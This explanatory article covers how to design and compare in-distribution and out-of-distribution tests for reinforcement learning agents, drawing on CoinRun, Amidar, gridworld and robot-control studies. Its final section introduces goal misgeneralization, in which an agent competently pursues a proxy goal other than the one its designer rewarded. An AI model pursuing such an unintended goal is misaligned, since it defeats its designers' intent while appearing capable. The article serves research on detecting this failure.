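# Testing reinforcement learning agents in and out of distribution: designing paired environments and comparing the results

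## What makes a test environment in-distribution or out-of-distribution?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers often test the program twice after training. An in-distribution (ID) test uses environments like those of training, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses environments that differ in a chosen way. The meaning of a difference between the two results depends on which environments the tester counts as "like those of training".

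A maze on a grid eleven squares wide, containing a mouse and a piece of cheese, can illustrate the basic terms. The agent is the program that moves the mouse. At each step it receives an image of the grid and picks one of four moves. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick, usually a neural network. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for every other step. An episode is one run from the starting square until the mouse reaches the cheese or a step limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. Many training algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that quick success counts for more. Without discounting, the mean return over many episodes is the share of mazes solved.

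A level is one particular maze, including its walls and the starting squares of the mouse and the cheese. A generator program produces levels at random, and the generator together with its probabilities defines the level distribution.

### Three test sets and two gaps

Suppose the agent trains on 500 mazes from this generator. A tester can then freeze the policy, so that it stops learning, and measure the agent's mean score on three sets of levels. The first set is the 500 training mazes. The second, the ID test, consists of unseen mazes from the same generator. The third, the OOD test, comes from a changed version of the generator, for example one that builds mazes with far fewer walls.

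The fall from the training score to the OOD score then splits into two parts:

training score − OOD score = (training score − ID score) + (ID score − OOD score)

One agent might score 0.95 on its training mazes, 0.90 on fresh mazes from the same generator and 0.40 on mazes from the changed generator. Its score falls by 0.55 in total, with 0.05 of the fall appearing on the fresh mazes and the other 0.50 when the generator changes. A second agent might score 0.95, 0.45 and 0.40. Its total fall is also 0.55, but 0.50 of that appears on fresh mazes from the original generator. This agent has largely memorised its 500 training mazes, and changing the generator lowers its score by only another 0.05. A tester who skipped the middle set would report the same result for both agents and would probably blame the missing walls for both falls, which would be wrong for the second agent.

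Leaving out the middle set can also hide a problem. If the changed mazes happen to be easier, an agent might score 0.95 on the training mazes, 0.70 on new mazes of the same kind, and 0.90 on the changed mazes. The fall of 0.05 from the first score to the last looks harmless, but about a quarter of the agent's success on the training mazes depended on having seen those exact mazes before.

Both parts are generalization gaps, which have weaknesses as a measure. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that a random policy is likely to have a gap of zero, since it does equally badly everywhere. They add that the size of the gap may be uninformative if the reward functions of the two settings are not comparable. They advise reporting the test score first and the gap as a supplement.

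### The CoinRun experiment

In much early work, researchers tested agents on the same levels they had used for training, so they did not measure the first of the two gaps. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) objected in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the field's most common benchmarks still encouraged this. In a blog post of the same name about this work, OpenAI compared the practice to testing on the training set in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples and a separate test set is routine.

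The 2018 experiment used CoinRun, a platform game built for the purpose. A character starts at the far left of each level, and a coin lies at the far right (later experimenters moved the coin to study agents that pursue the wrong goal). Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward. A random seed fully determines each level, so the experimenter can generate a practically unlimited number of levels and know exactly which ones the agent has seen.

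Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth trained on a new level every episode, about two million in total. The researchers repeated the procedure five times with newly generated training sets. They averaged each final score over 10,000 episodes and did not fine-tune the agents on the test levels. They did all this with both a plain three-layer network and a deeper one. The table shows some of their results, as percentages of levels solved.

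| Training levels | Plain network, training levels | Plain network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

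With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all the levels they had trained on and about two thirds of unseen levels. As the training set grew to 16,000 levels, the plain network's gap between the two scores shrank from 32.7 points to 1.7. Its score on unseen levels rose by 21 points, but its training score fell by ten, which accounts for about a third of the shrinkage. The change in the gap is therefore larger than the agent's actual improvement.

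The number of training levels needed to close the first gap depends on the game, so a tester cannot assume that any particular number is enough. In a set of randomly generated mazes from the same study, an agent trained on 16,000 levels solved 99 percent of its training mazes but only 87 percent of new ones, and the difference disappeared at around 128,000 levels. If an agent meets a new level in every episode, however, the first gap is close to zero because the training score is already a score on unseen levels, as the bottom row of the table shows.

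Training and evaluating agents in identical environments has continued despite criticism. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice as typical of traditional benchmarks. The paper studies Atari games, where an agent usually trains on one fixed game, so there are no new in-distribution levels to test it on and only a changed game provides an informative test. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues altered 15 games in ways meant to make them simpler or at least no harder. Human players, after a short practice on the original, did better on 13 of the altered games. The best of the standard deep learning agents lost more than half its score on 10 of them. The human results make it hard to attribute those losses to increased difficulty.

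### Levels as settings of a context

The usual way to make "a changed generator" precise is to use a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a single environment. It specifies the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward, and where episodes start. The contextual version adds a variable called the context, which is set at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the end. Kirk and colleagues use a definition in which the context may be a random seed, an identification number or a list of parameters, and can affect everything about the environment except the set of actions. In the mouse example, the context is whatever determines the walls and the starting squares.

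Write c for a context, p for a probability distribution over contexts, and R(π, c) for the expected return of policy π in the level that c produces. The score of the policy under p is then the average

J(π, p) = E_{c∼p}[R(π, c)]

and the three test sets differ only in the distribution that goes into this formula. The training score averages over the finite list of training contexts. For the ID score p is the distribution that list came from, and for the OOD score some other distribution q takes its place. Chance events within an episode, such as an enemy that moves at random, do not count as context on Kirk and colleagues' convention, even where a seed controls them in the software. The framework remains the common one: *Before We Adapt* (2026) describes most work on this kind of generalization as relying on it.

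When levels have parameters, a tester can describe where a test level lies relative to the training levels. Interpolation means testing at values inside the range that training covered, and extrapolation means testing outside it. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated world in which friction and gravity can vary. In training, either friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is plain interpolation, and a test at friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 is an intermediate case they call combinatorial interpolation, because training covered each value but never the two together.

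Their survey describes the combinatorial case in two ways that do not quite agree. One is a set of values that each occurred in training, but never together. The other is the convex hull of the training settings, which is the smallest set that contains those settings and every straight line between its own points. Here the hull is a triangle containing only pairs that add up to at least 1.5, so the pair (0.5, 0.5) fits only the first description, while (0.8, 0.8) fits both. A report that uses the term should state which description it means.

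Many studies treat interpolation as the ID test and extrapolation as the OOD test. In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) sample 20 contexts each for training, interpolation and extrapolation, with no overlap. They run each trained agent ten times per context and report the average return for each set, which gives the three numbers needed for the two-part gap. Interpolation is ID when training covers the whole range evenly, but it can be OOD when training skips part of the range. An agent trained at friction 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.9 to 1.0 would be interpolating at 0.75, but the test is OOD by the distributional definition because the training generator never produces that value. The friction-and-gravity pair (0.8, 0.8) is OOD for the same reason.

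Some parameters, such as colour scheme, have no order. No value lies between red and blue, so a colour is either among the training values or outside them. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered parameter to be the easiest test and extrapolation to an unseen unordered value to be the hardest. They place new combinations of unordered values and extrapolation along an ordered parameter in between. This likely ordering gives a tester some idea of how severe a planned change is.

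The framework has two limits that affect test design. First, if a generator's only control is its seed, a tester can choose how many levels to train on and little else. Seeds have no structure, so seed 900 is no further from seed 1 than seed 2 is. An OOD test along a chosen dimension needs a generator that exposes that dimension as a setting. Second, the agent may lack information it needs. Benad and colleagues include tasks in which a hidden setting reverses the effect of every motor command. A policy without memory cannot detect the reversal, so it must do poorly in at least one of the two versions. A low score there reflects missing information, which more training levels would not supply.

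### The agent's own part in what it meets

The distinctions so far classify levels, but a reinforcement learning agent's actions determine which states it meets within a level, in both training and testing. Two agents trained on the same 500 mazes may have gathered quite different experience if one followed the shortest routes and the other explored every dead end. In supervised learning, classifying the test examples would be almost enough, because a model's answer to one example doesn't affect the next.

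Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide up states instead of levels. On-policy states are those that the trained agent meets, with more than some small probability, when it follows its own policy from the usual start. Off-policy states are ones that this agent does not normally meet although some other policy could reach them from the same start. Unreachable states are legal under the rules, but no policy can get to them from where training episodes begin. One of their examples is a grid in which every move goes one column to the right, either straight or diagonally. From its fixed start the agent can never get to the upper left corner, though anyone who placed it there would find the goal still within reach. (They call success on off-policy states interpolation and success on unreachable states extrapolation,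 a different use of the words from the one that concerns parameters.)

To produce off-policy states, the tester can interrupt the agent with 10 or 20 random moves, or hand it a game that a person or another trained agent has already partly played. To produce unreachable states, the tester needs a simulator that allows edits to the game itself. Witty and colleagues built one for Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points by travelling along the lines of a board while avoiding five enemies. In one test, they marked a single line segment as already travelled before play began. This left the board slightly nearer to completion, yet the agent collected about a tenth of its usual reward. The agent mostly stood still after changes like this, and also when it started from an unfamiliar square.

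To check whether the edited games were simply harder, they trained a separate agent on each of five kinds of edit. Four of these agents earned between 74 and 94 percent of the original agent's normal reward, so good play was possible in those conditions. The fifth, trained with some enemies removed, earned only 14 percent, so the check doesn't show whether good play was possible with that edit. The control is worth copying, although the evidence comes from one game and one family of algorithms.

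Whether an agent could have reached a state during training is separate from whether the level is ID or OOD. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, trained agents on 200 layouts of a four-room maze and tested them on 200 others. A test layout counts as reachable only if its doorways and goal both match those of some training layout; otherwise the agent could not have encountered any of its states during training. All the test layouts were unreachable, but the test was still ID because both sets came from the same distribution. Even an ordinary ID test can therefore require a good deal of generalization.

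They also show that an agent's competence can narrow what it learns. In a toy example, four training levels each have a different starting position and background colour. As long as the agent keeps to the best route, the colour alone predicts the correct move. A standard agent learned all four levels perfectly but failed on a fifth with a white background. Agents that began each training episode by moving at random saw every position with every colour, so colour was no longer a reliable cue, and they did better on the white level. That level is ID if the level generator could have produced a white background but happened not to in four draws, and OOD if it could never have produced one. A published result needs to describe the generator because readers can't tell which is true from the levels alone.

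*Bad Habits* (2023) introduced the term policy confounding for such false regularities, which arise because the policy influences what the agent observes. They can break down even when the level distribution stays the same, as soon as something pushes the agent off its usual path. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this out-of-trajectory failure from failures under changed rewards, observations or dynamics. An OOD test can easily mix the two, since a changed maze also forces the mouse onto unfamiliar routes. A simple way to tell them apart is to rerun the ID test with a few random moves inserted early in each episode. If the score drops sharply there too, some of the OOD gap may come from leaving the usual path, whatever the tester changed in the generator.

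## What should change between the two environments, by how much, and what should stay fixed?

An OOD test score is hard to interpret unless the tester knows exactly what differs between the two environments. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues illustrated this in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020) with a square room that holds one reward, where the episode ends when the agent collects it. They trained agent A with the reward anywhere in the room and agent B with the reward only in the southern quadrant. Both agents started from random positions.

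With the reward in the southern quadrant, agent A succeeded in 98.8 percent of episodes and agent B in 96.5 percent, so the two looked about equally capable. The researchers then drew levels the same way but moved the reward to an arbitrary place before each episode. They ran 1,000 of these episodes per agent and estimated the success rate for each quadrant.

| Reward moved to | Agent A | Agent B |
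|---|---|---|
| South | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| West | 98.8 | 71.1 |
| East | 98.7 | 50.7 |
| North | 98.5 | 23.0 |

Agent A did equally well everywhere, so the other quadrants are not inherently harder, and B's failures must come from its narrower training. B's success rate averages 61 percent over the four quadrants, but it is nearly perfect in the south and only one in four episodes in the north. Because the average doesn't show this variation, Déletang and colleagues recommend dividing up the range of possible changes and estimating success in each part. They observe that B's success falls with distance from the southern quadrant. That fits the low score in the north but does not explain why east and west differ by 20 points. With only one agent B, that difference may be due to chance in a single training run.

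### What each kind of change can reveal

The pick-up experiment changed an object's position. Failure after this change suggests that the agent learned where to go rather than how to find the object. A tester can also change the relation between a feature and the reward, a level's appearance or dynamics, the start state, other agents' behaviour, or the length of the task, and failure means something different in each case.

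In some training levels, a feature always accompanies the reward. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent in T-shaped mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the side that held a reward pill. They trained another on all four combinations of floor and side. When the floor matched the pill's side, both agents went to the pill at least 98.7 percent of the time. When the researchers set the pill's side independently of the floor, the agent from the matched mazes found the pill only about half the time, while the other agent still succeeded in 99.6 percent of episodes. This failure shows that the first agent followed the floor type instead of the pill. In a richer environment, however, telling two possible goals apart requires specially built levels.

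A change of appearance alters what the agent sees but not what it should do. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, give the example of CoinRun, where a new background texture leaves the best action the same. An agent that fails after such a change depends on surface detail. Adding noise to the observations is a less clean test because it also destroys information. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, did this in Thrower, where a simulated arm throws a ball into a box. For agents trained on 100 random seeds, random noise with a variance of 0.2 lowered the mean return from −49.8 to −93.7. Some of that loss may reflect over-reliance on exact readings, but even a perfect policy would probably throw worse with noisy readings.

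Dynamics are the rules that link an action to its result, such as gravity, friction or the mass of a limb. If an agent fails when the dynamics change, it has probably tuned its actions to one set of physical conditions. In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) trained agents to swing up pendulums of five lengths between 0.07 and 1.58. They scaled the scores so that 0 matched a random agent and 1 matched an agent trained only on the default length. Their own method scored 1.01 on new lengths inside the training range and −0.03 on lengths outside it, which went up to 10. The motor may be too weak to lift the longest pendulums under any policy, so the drop may not be due only to a failure to generalize.

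Changing the start state leaves the rules and the layout alone, so failure suggests that the agent acts well only along its usual path. Pushing the agent partway through an episode tests the same thing. Déletang and colleagues did this in a corridor where a patch of grass or sand at the entrance indicated which end held the reward. Without a push, an agent with internal memory and an agent without it both went to the correct end at least 97.7 percent of the time. The agent without memory walked along one wall after grass and the other wall after sand, so its position showed which cue it had seen. When the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall, the agent with memory still succeeded in 99.6 percent of episodes, but the agent without memory succeeded in only 10.7 percent after one cue and 0.4 percent after the other. Guessing would have given about 50 percent, so these scores show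 that its position controlled its choice.

An agent also learns to deal with the other agents in its environment. If its score falls when a tester replaces an opponent with an equally strong one that plays differently, it may have learned to exploit the old opponent's habits. Déletang and colleagues show in a small example how to test whether one agent's behavior depends on another's. Two agents, blue and red, step left or right at the same moment. One chooses at random and the other tries to copy it, taking a random step 10 percent of the time. An observer cannot tell which is the copier just by watching them. The researchers forced red to step left. If blue stepped right, the estimated probability that blue was the leader rose from 0.5 to 0.82, and if blue also stepped left, it fell to 0.36.

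Lengthening a task can expose small errors that build up or memory that fades, and shortening it can expose habits that are no longer useful. In another of the gridworlds, the agent needed a key to reach a reward behind a door that was sometimes closed. An agent trained only with closed doors also fetched the key when the door was already open. It still collected the reward, so the detour would show up only in the number of steps, not in the success rate. Length is hard to change alone, because a larger maze also has more walls and more places for the cheese, and it makes a fixed step limit tighter.

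### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose the mouse's score falls from 0.90 to 0.40 after a tester repaints the walls and moves the cheese. The paint, the move or the combination could be responsible. If new paint alone gives 0.88 and a new position alone gives 0.42, the position explains most of the fall. If they instead give 0.88 and 0.86, the agent can handle either change but not both together. Testers should therefore change one factor at a time first, then test combinations if they have reason to expect an interaction. Testing seven on/off changes separately takes eight settings, including the original, while testing every combination takes 128.

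Changing two things at once can also hide a failure. In the matched T-mazes, replacing grass with sand and moving the pill to the other side turns one training maze into the other, so the agent that chose its direction by the floor would pass this test.

A tester can build a clean pair of environments as follows.

1. Write one generator for both settings. Two separate programs are likely to differ in details such as the step limit or the size of the reward.
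2. Add one switch to the generator. With the switch off, it must produce the training distribution.
3. Give the walls, the start position, the cheese and any moving enemies separate sequences of random numbers. With a single shared sequence, a switch that uses one extra number shifts all the later draws and changes the walls too.
4. Choose seeds that the agent did not train on, and generate a level from each seed twice, with the switch off and with it on.
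5. Compare the two versions of every level automatically. Only the intended item should differ. Also compare the length of the shortest route, the step limit, the highest possible reward and the range of values in the observations.
6. Run a policy that the change should not affect, such as a planner with a full map, and confirm that its score stays the same.
7. Freeze the trained agent, run it on both versions, and store the results pair by pair.

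Déletang and colleagues describe a simulator that treats each run as a deterministic calculation from a random seed ω. The next state of the world is W(w, a, ω), where w is the current state and a is the agent's action. The tester can rewind a run, change one item and replay it. Any difference between the two runs then results from that change, including differences caused by the agent's response to it.

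Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Imagine that an agent solves 450 of 500 mazes with the switch off and 400 with it on. In 60 mazes it succeeds only with the switch off, and in 10 it succeeds only with the switch on. With n pairs, b losses and g gains, the difference is (b − g)/n and its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation, is

√(b + g − (b − g)²/n) / n

Here the difference is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.016. With two separate samples of 500 mazes and the same success rates, the standard error would be about 0.022. These standard errors reflect only the random choice of mazes, because all the results come from one trained agent.

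Some side effects are unavoidable. For example, moving the cheese usually changes its distance from the mouse. The tester can look separately at the pairs in which the shortest route stayed the same length. If the score falls just as much in those pairs, a longer route is not the cause.

### Making sure one policy can succeed in both settings

A pair can differ in only one factor and still be unfair. Irpan and Song propose a requirement that they call the principle of unchanged optimality, which is that a single policy should be optimal in every training, validation and test environment. In the notation of the previous section, there must be a policy π* such that

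R(π*, c) = max_π R(π, c) for every context c in either setting

where the maximum runs over the policies that the agent could in principle learn. Supervised learning meets this requirement almost automatically, because a picture doesn't have the label "dog" in one data set and "cat" in another. In reinforcement learning, two environments can look identical to the agent and call for different actions. Irpan and Song concentrate on test environments from the training distribution, but the requirement matters at least as much when the tester changes the distribution on purpose.

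They use gravity and friction in simulated robots as their main example of how the principle fails. The agent often observes only the current positions and velocities of its joints, and it can't tell from these how strong gravity is. Some policy without memory will still have the highest average score across all the environments, but it won't be the best in each one.

An experiment by Ndir and colleagues shows how much it can help an agent to observe the parameter that changes. In MountainCar, a car in a valley must build up momentum to reach a hilltop. They trained agents with engine powers of −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, where a negative power reverses the effect of every command. They used the same learning algorithm with the power either hidden or included in the observation, and measured the area under the reward curve during training, averaged over ten runs. The agent scored 1,722 with the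 power hidden and 1,104,599 with it visible. An agent that inferred the power from recent movements scored 510,677. As with the reversed motor commands in the previous section, an agent without this information has to guess which way a command will push the car. Their test set also included a power of 0, at which presumably no policy can drive the car out of the valley.

Hiding a parameter from an agent does not always lower its score. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Ndir and colleagues varied the time between steps, and agents scored about the same whether they could see this setting (283,847) or not (287,170). In a task with a four-legged robot, agents that could see the mass of the robot's body did much worse than agents that could not. An agent given extra information therefore may not learn to use it.

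Whether a pair meets the principle also depends on the type of agent. In the corridor with the grass or sand cue, an agent with memory can respond correctly whether or not the tester pushes it. An agent without memory sees the same thing at the right-hand wall whether it walked there or was pushed, but the correct end differs between the two cases, so no policy without memory could be optimal in both settings. The experiment was still useful because it was designed to test whether the agent relied on its position, but the low score would be poor evidence of a general failure to adapt.

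Before running a test, a tester can look for two situations that give the agent identical information but require different actions. If any exist, Irpan and Song suggest showing the agent the hidden parameter or letting the policy use its history. A tester who wants to study behaviour under uncertainty can leave the parameter hidden, but should then compare the agent with the best single policy rather than the best policy for each environment.

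### An early benchmark with three ranges

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues tried to create a standard test of how well agents handle changed dynamics. They took six control tasks, including CartPole, MountainCar and two simulated walking robots, and made two or three physical parameters adjustable in each. Each task had a default version with fixed values, a random version that drew new values every episode from a range around the default, and an extreme version that drew them from either side of the random range.

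| Task and parameter | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, length | 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 |
| Pendulum, mass | 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 |
| HalfCheetah, motor power | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 or 1.1 to 1.3 |
| HalfCheetah, body density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| HalfCheetah, joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 |

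Packer and colleagues trained agents on each of the three versions and tested them on all three, giving nine combinations. Most agents trained for 15,000 episodes and were tested for 1,000, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure five times. They counted successes, such as walking 20 metres, instead of adding up rewards. A heavier body changes the energy penalty in the reward, but the criterion for success is still walking 20 metres.

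They reduced the nine results to three numbers. "Default" is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the default version, and "interpolation" is the same for the random version. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of three success rates: trained on default and tested on random, trained on default and tested on extreme, and trained on random and tested on extreme. The table gives some of the averages over the six tasks, in percent.

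| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that two standard learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, generalized better overall than two specialized methods, EPOpt and RL². EPOpt concentrates training on the episodes with the worst results. It improved on PPO in the version shown here, but it mostly failed to learn when they combined it with A2C. RL², which uses a network with memory so that the agent can adapt to the environment it is in, was hard to train.

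The study made an important distinction between near and distant changes, but its design limits what we can conclude from the drops in score. The researchers chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. The table is therefore better evidence about differences between algorithms than about how fragile agents are in general. The extreme version also moves every parameter outside the random range at once. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO scored 85.5 percent for default, 39.7 for interpolation and 10.4 for extrapolation, but we can't separate the effects of power, density and friction from these figures.

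The parameters were hidden from the agents, so the pairs may also break the principle of unchanged optimality. This seems to have done little harm in the random version, where EPOpt with PPO succeeded almost as often as in the default version. A policy can meet a success threshold everywhere without being optimal anywhere. The effect in the extreme version is less clear, because an agent could fail there through unfamiliarity, missing information or greater difficulty. The nine combinations included agents trained and tested on the extreme version. Their scores help to measure its difficulty, but the three summary numbers leave them out.

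### Harder levels as a rival explanation

Any agent is likely to do worse when the task becomes harder. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) relies on this to find failures efficiently. In Frozen Lake, where an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, the method looks for failures on maps with more holes. Testers can add obstacles or enemies in other games, and start the system further from its stable position in control tasks. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but when comparing ID and OOD scores, if the OOD maps have more holes, a lower score doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused the failures.

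One control, which Witty and colleagues used in Amidar, is to train a second agent in the changed setting. Write π_p for the agent trained on the original distribution p and π_q for one trained in the same way on the changed distribution q. The gap then splits into two parts:

J(π_p, p) − J(π_p, q) = [J(π_p, p) − J(π_q, q)] + [J(π_q, q) − J(π_p, q)]

The first bracket estimates how much harder the changed setting is for agents that have trained in it. The second is the original agent's shortfall against an agent with the right training. If the original agent scores 0.90 in distribution and 0.40 out of distribution, and the second agent scores 0.60 on the changed levels, then about 0.30 of the fall reflects difficulty and 0.20 reflects the difference in training. If the second agent learns badly, its low score makes the levels look harder than they are. (Where the highest possible scores differ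 between the settings, the comparison needs a further correction.)

Another approach is to make the changed task easier. *HackAtari* (2024) provides altered versions of Atari games, and Blüml and colleagues used simplified games from it on which people mostly improved and the agents' scores collapsed. They measured each person's or agent's change relative to their own score on the original game, so that differences in initial skill would not affect the comparison. They tested several widely used algorithms, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, so the result does not depend on one training method. Agents that received information about objects instead of raw images also failed to adapt, so poor image processing is unlikely to be the full explanation.

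The human results do not establish how difficult the altered games are for an agent, because people have years of experience with moving objects and other games. A simplification might also remove a cue that the agent used. Blüml and colleagues suggest that agents in maze games may learn a safe route that no longer works when the layout changes. Training a new agent from scratch on the simplified game would test whether the algorithm can master it. If it can, the original agent's low score is strong evidence that that agent learned something specific to the original game.

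### Choosing and checking the size of the change

Testing only one size of change can mislead. In the Thrower task, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the values of the starting state by increasing amounts. Agents trained on 100 seeds had a mean return of −49.7 with no change, −50.3 with a multiplier of 20 and −58.9 with a multiplier of 100. Testing only at 20 would have shown almost no effect, and testing only at 100 would have shown a clear loss but not where it began. It is better to test several sizes of change, starting from zero, which should reproduce the ID score.

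The raw size of a change is a poor guide to its effect in different tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that observation noise with a variance of 0.002 cut the mean return in CartPole from 122.4 to 35.8 for agents trained on 100 seeds. In Reacher, where an arm moves to a target point, a variance of 0.2 lowered the return only from −11.4 to −11.7.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, used a more comparable scale. They measured the noise relative to the normal spread of each observed quantity, then trained agents under different amounts of noise until their rewards settled. Compared with agents trained without noise, these agents earned about 1 percent less total reward under light noise, about 25 percent less under medium noise and about 50 percent less under strong noise. Because the agents had trained with the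 noise, the scale measures how much harder the task becomes even after adaptation. If a frozen agent, trained without noise, loses half its reward under strong noise, it has done no worse than an agent trained with that noise, but if it loses half under light noise, training could have prevented most of the loss.

Their main experiments changed the pattern of the noise and kept its size constant. The agents trained with noise that was independent from one step to the next. At a random moment in each test episode, the noise became correlated over time, as it might with a smudge on a camera lens. In the one-step version the noise at time t was

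Y_t = φY_{t−1} + ε_t

where ε_t is fresh random noise and φ sets how much of the previous value carries over. They illustrate the pattern with φ = 0.95. Anyone copying this design needs to watch for a side effect. If the fresh noise keeps its original size, the total variance settles at 1/(1 − φ²) times its old value, which is about ten times as large when φ = 0.95. To change only the correlation, the tester must multiply the fresh noise by √(1 − φ²), or about 0.31.

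Nasvytis and colleagues give reasons for caution about measuring a change with an OOD detector, a program that flags situations unlike those of training. They tested a leading detector that predicts the next state and raises an alarm when the prediction is wrong. They scored it by the probability that it gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen changed step than to a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The detector averaged 0.59 when correlated noise affected the observations and 0.57 when it affected the state itself. Their own detector, which uses patterns over ten steps, did better in nearly all of these tests, but the older one was usually better at detecting severe changes of other kinds, such as a strong constant force.

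A larger change does not guarantee a higher detection score. When the researchers altered body mass in Reacher, the older detector scored 0.64 for the minor change and 0.56 for the severe one. A tester can't establish that two environments are alike just because a detector flags no difference. The tester knows what the switch does, so comparing the levels directly is more reliable.

A start state chosen at random may already be hopeless. A robot that is halfway to the ground will fall whichever policy takes over. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, avoided this by starting each agent in the middle of a successful run by another, independently trained agent. They trained 160 agents in four simulated robot tasks, ten for each combination of task and algorithm. They recorded 200 runs per agent, kept the 100 with the highest returns, and took five states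 from each of those runs. The agent under test then had to continue from one of these states without falling.

In the humanoid robot task, agents trained with PPO failed when started from 81.6 percent of the states that other PPO agents had produced. The agents that had produced those states failed from only 3.9 percent of them, so nearly all were recoverable. With another algorithm, SAC, the two rates were 38.0 and 0.9 percent. In the task with a four-legged robot, which is harder to tip over, PPO agents failed only 3.5 percent of the time. Lan and colleagues observed that each humanoid agent balanced in its own fixed posture and had to correct an unfamiliar one when it took over.

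The original agents' low failure rate shows only that an agent already using the right posture can survive from these states. A further experiment gives better evidence that one policy can handle many postures. When SAC agents could sometimes restart from states in their own earlier training runs, their failure rate on other SAC agents' states fell from 38.0 to 5.8 percent, and they did no worse from the usual start.

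These takeovers can also form a graded series. A few random moves produce a small departure from the usual path, and states from other agents usually produce a larger one. Sorting the other agents by training algorithm gives only a rough order. In the humanoid task, SAC agents failed from 38.0 percent of the states produced by other SAC agents, 33.6 percent of those produced by agents trained with a different algorithm, TD3, and 83.8 percent of those produced by agents trained with a variant of PPO designed to resist disturbed observations.

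The agent's own estimate of its future reward may be a better guide. For SAC agents in the humanoid task, this estimate averaged 590 on their own states. On states from other SAC agents, it averaged 305 when the agent being tested went on to succeed and 103 when it failed. On Hopper the figures were 363, 355 and 337, which are too close to sort states with much confidence. Testers who grade start states this way should first check, on a separate set of states, that the estimate distinguishes the agent's successes from its failures.

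## How can a test show that a competent agent is pursuing the wrong goal?

A well-built pair of environments can show that moving the cheese lowers an agent's score, but the score alone isn't enough to tell how the agent fails. Suppose the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent finds it in only 20 percent of mazes once a tester places it at random. The agent could score 0.20 by wandering about and bumping into walls, or by taking the shortest route to the upper right corner every time and picking up the cheese only when it lies on the way.

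The wandering mouse shows a capability failure, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or acts without direction out of distribution. The mouse that heads for the corner shows goal misgeneralization, in which the agent acts competently but pursues a goal other than the true goal, the one the designer's reward function rewards. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal because it led to the same behaviour as reaching the cheese throughout training. Both goals earned full reward, so the reward did not favour either one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally states that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one.

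Capability failures and wrong goals need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of how the world responds to its actions and a separate estimate of the reward. Improving the world model would probably reduce capability failures, but if the reward estimate is wrong, doing so could also make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

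### Three games with a changed reward

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem in deep reinforcement learning. They modified games from Procgen, a suite that generates levels randomly and includes a version of CoinRun. Their agents saw only screen pixels and trained with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. With so many levels, the agents are unlikely to have failed because they memorised individual ones.

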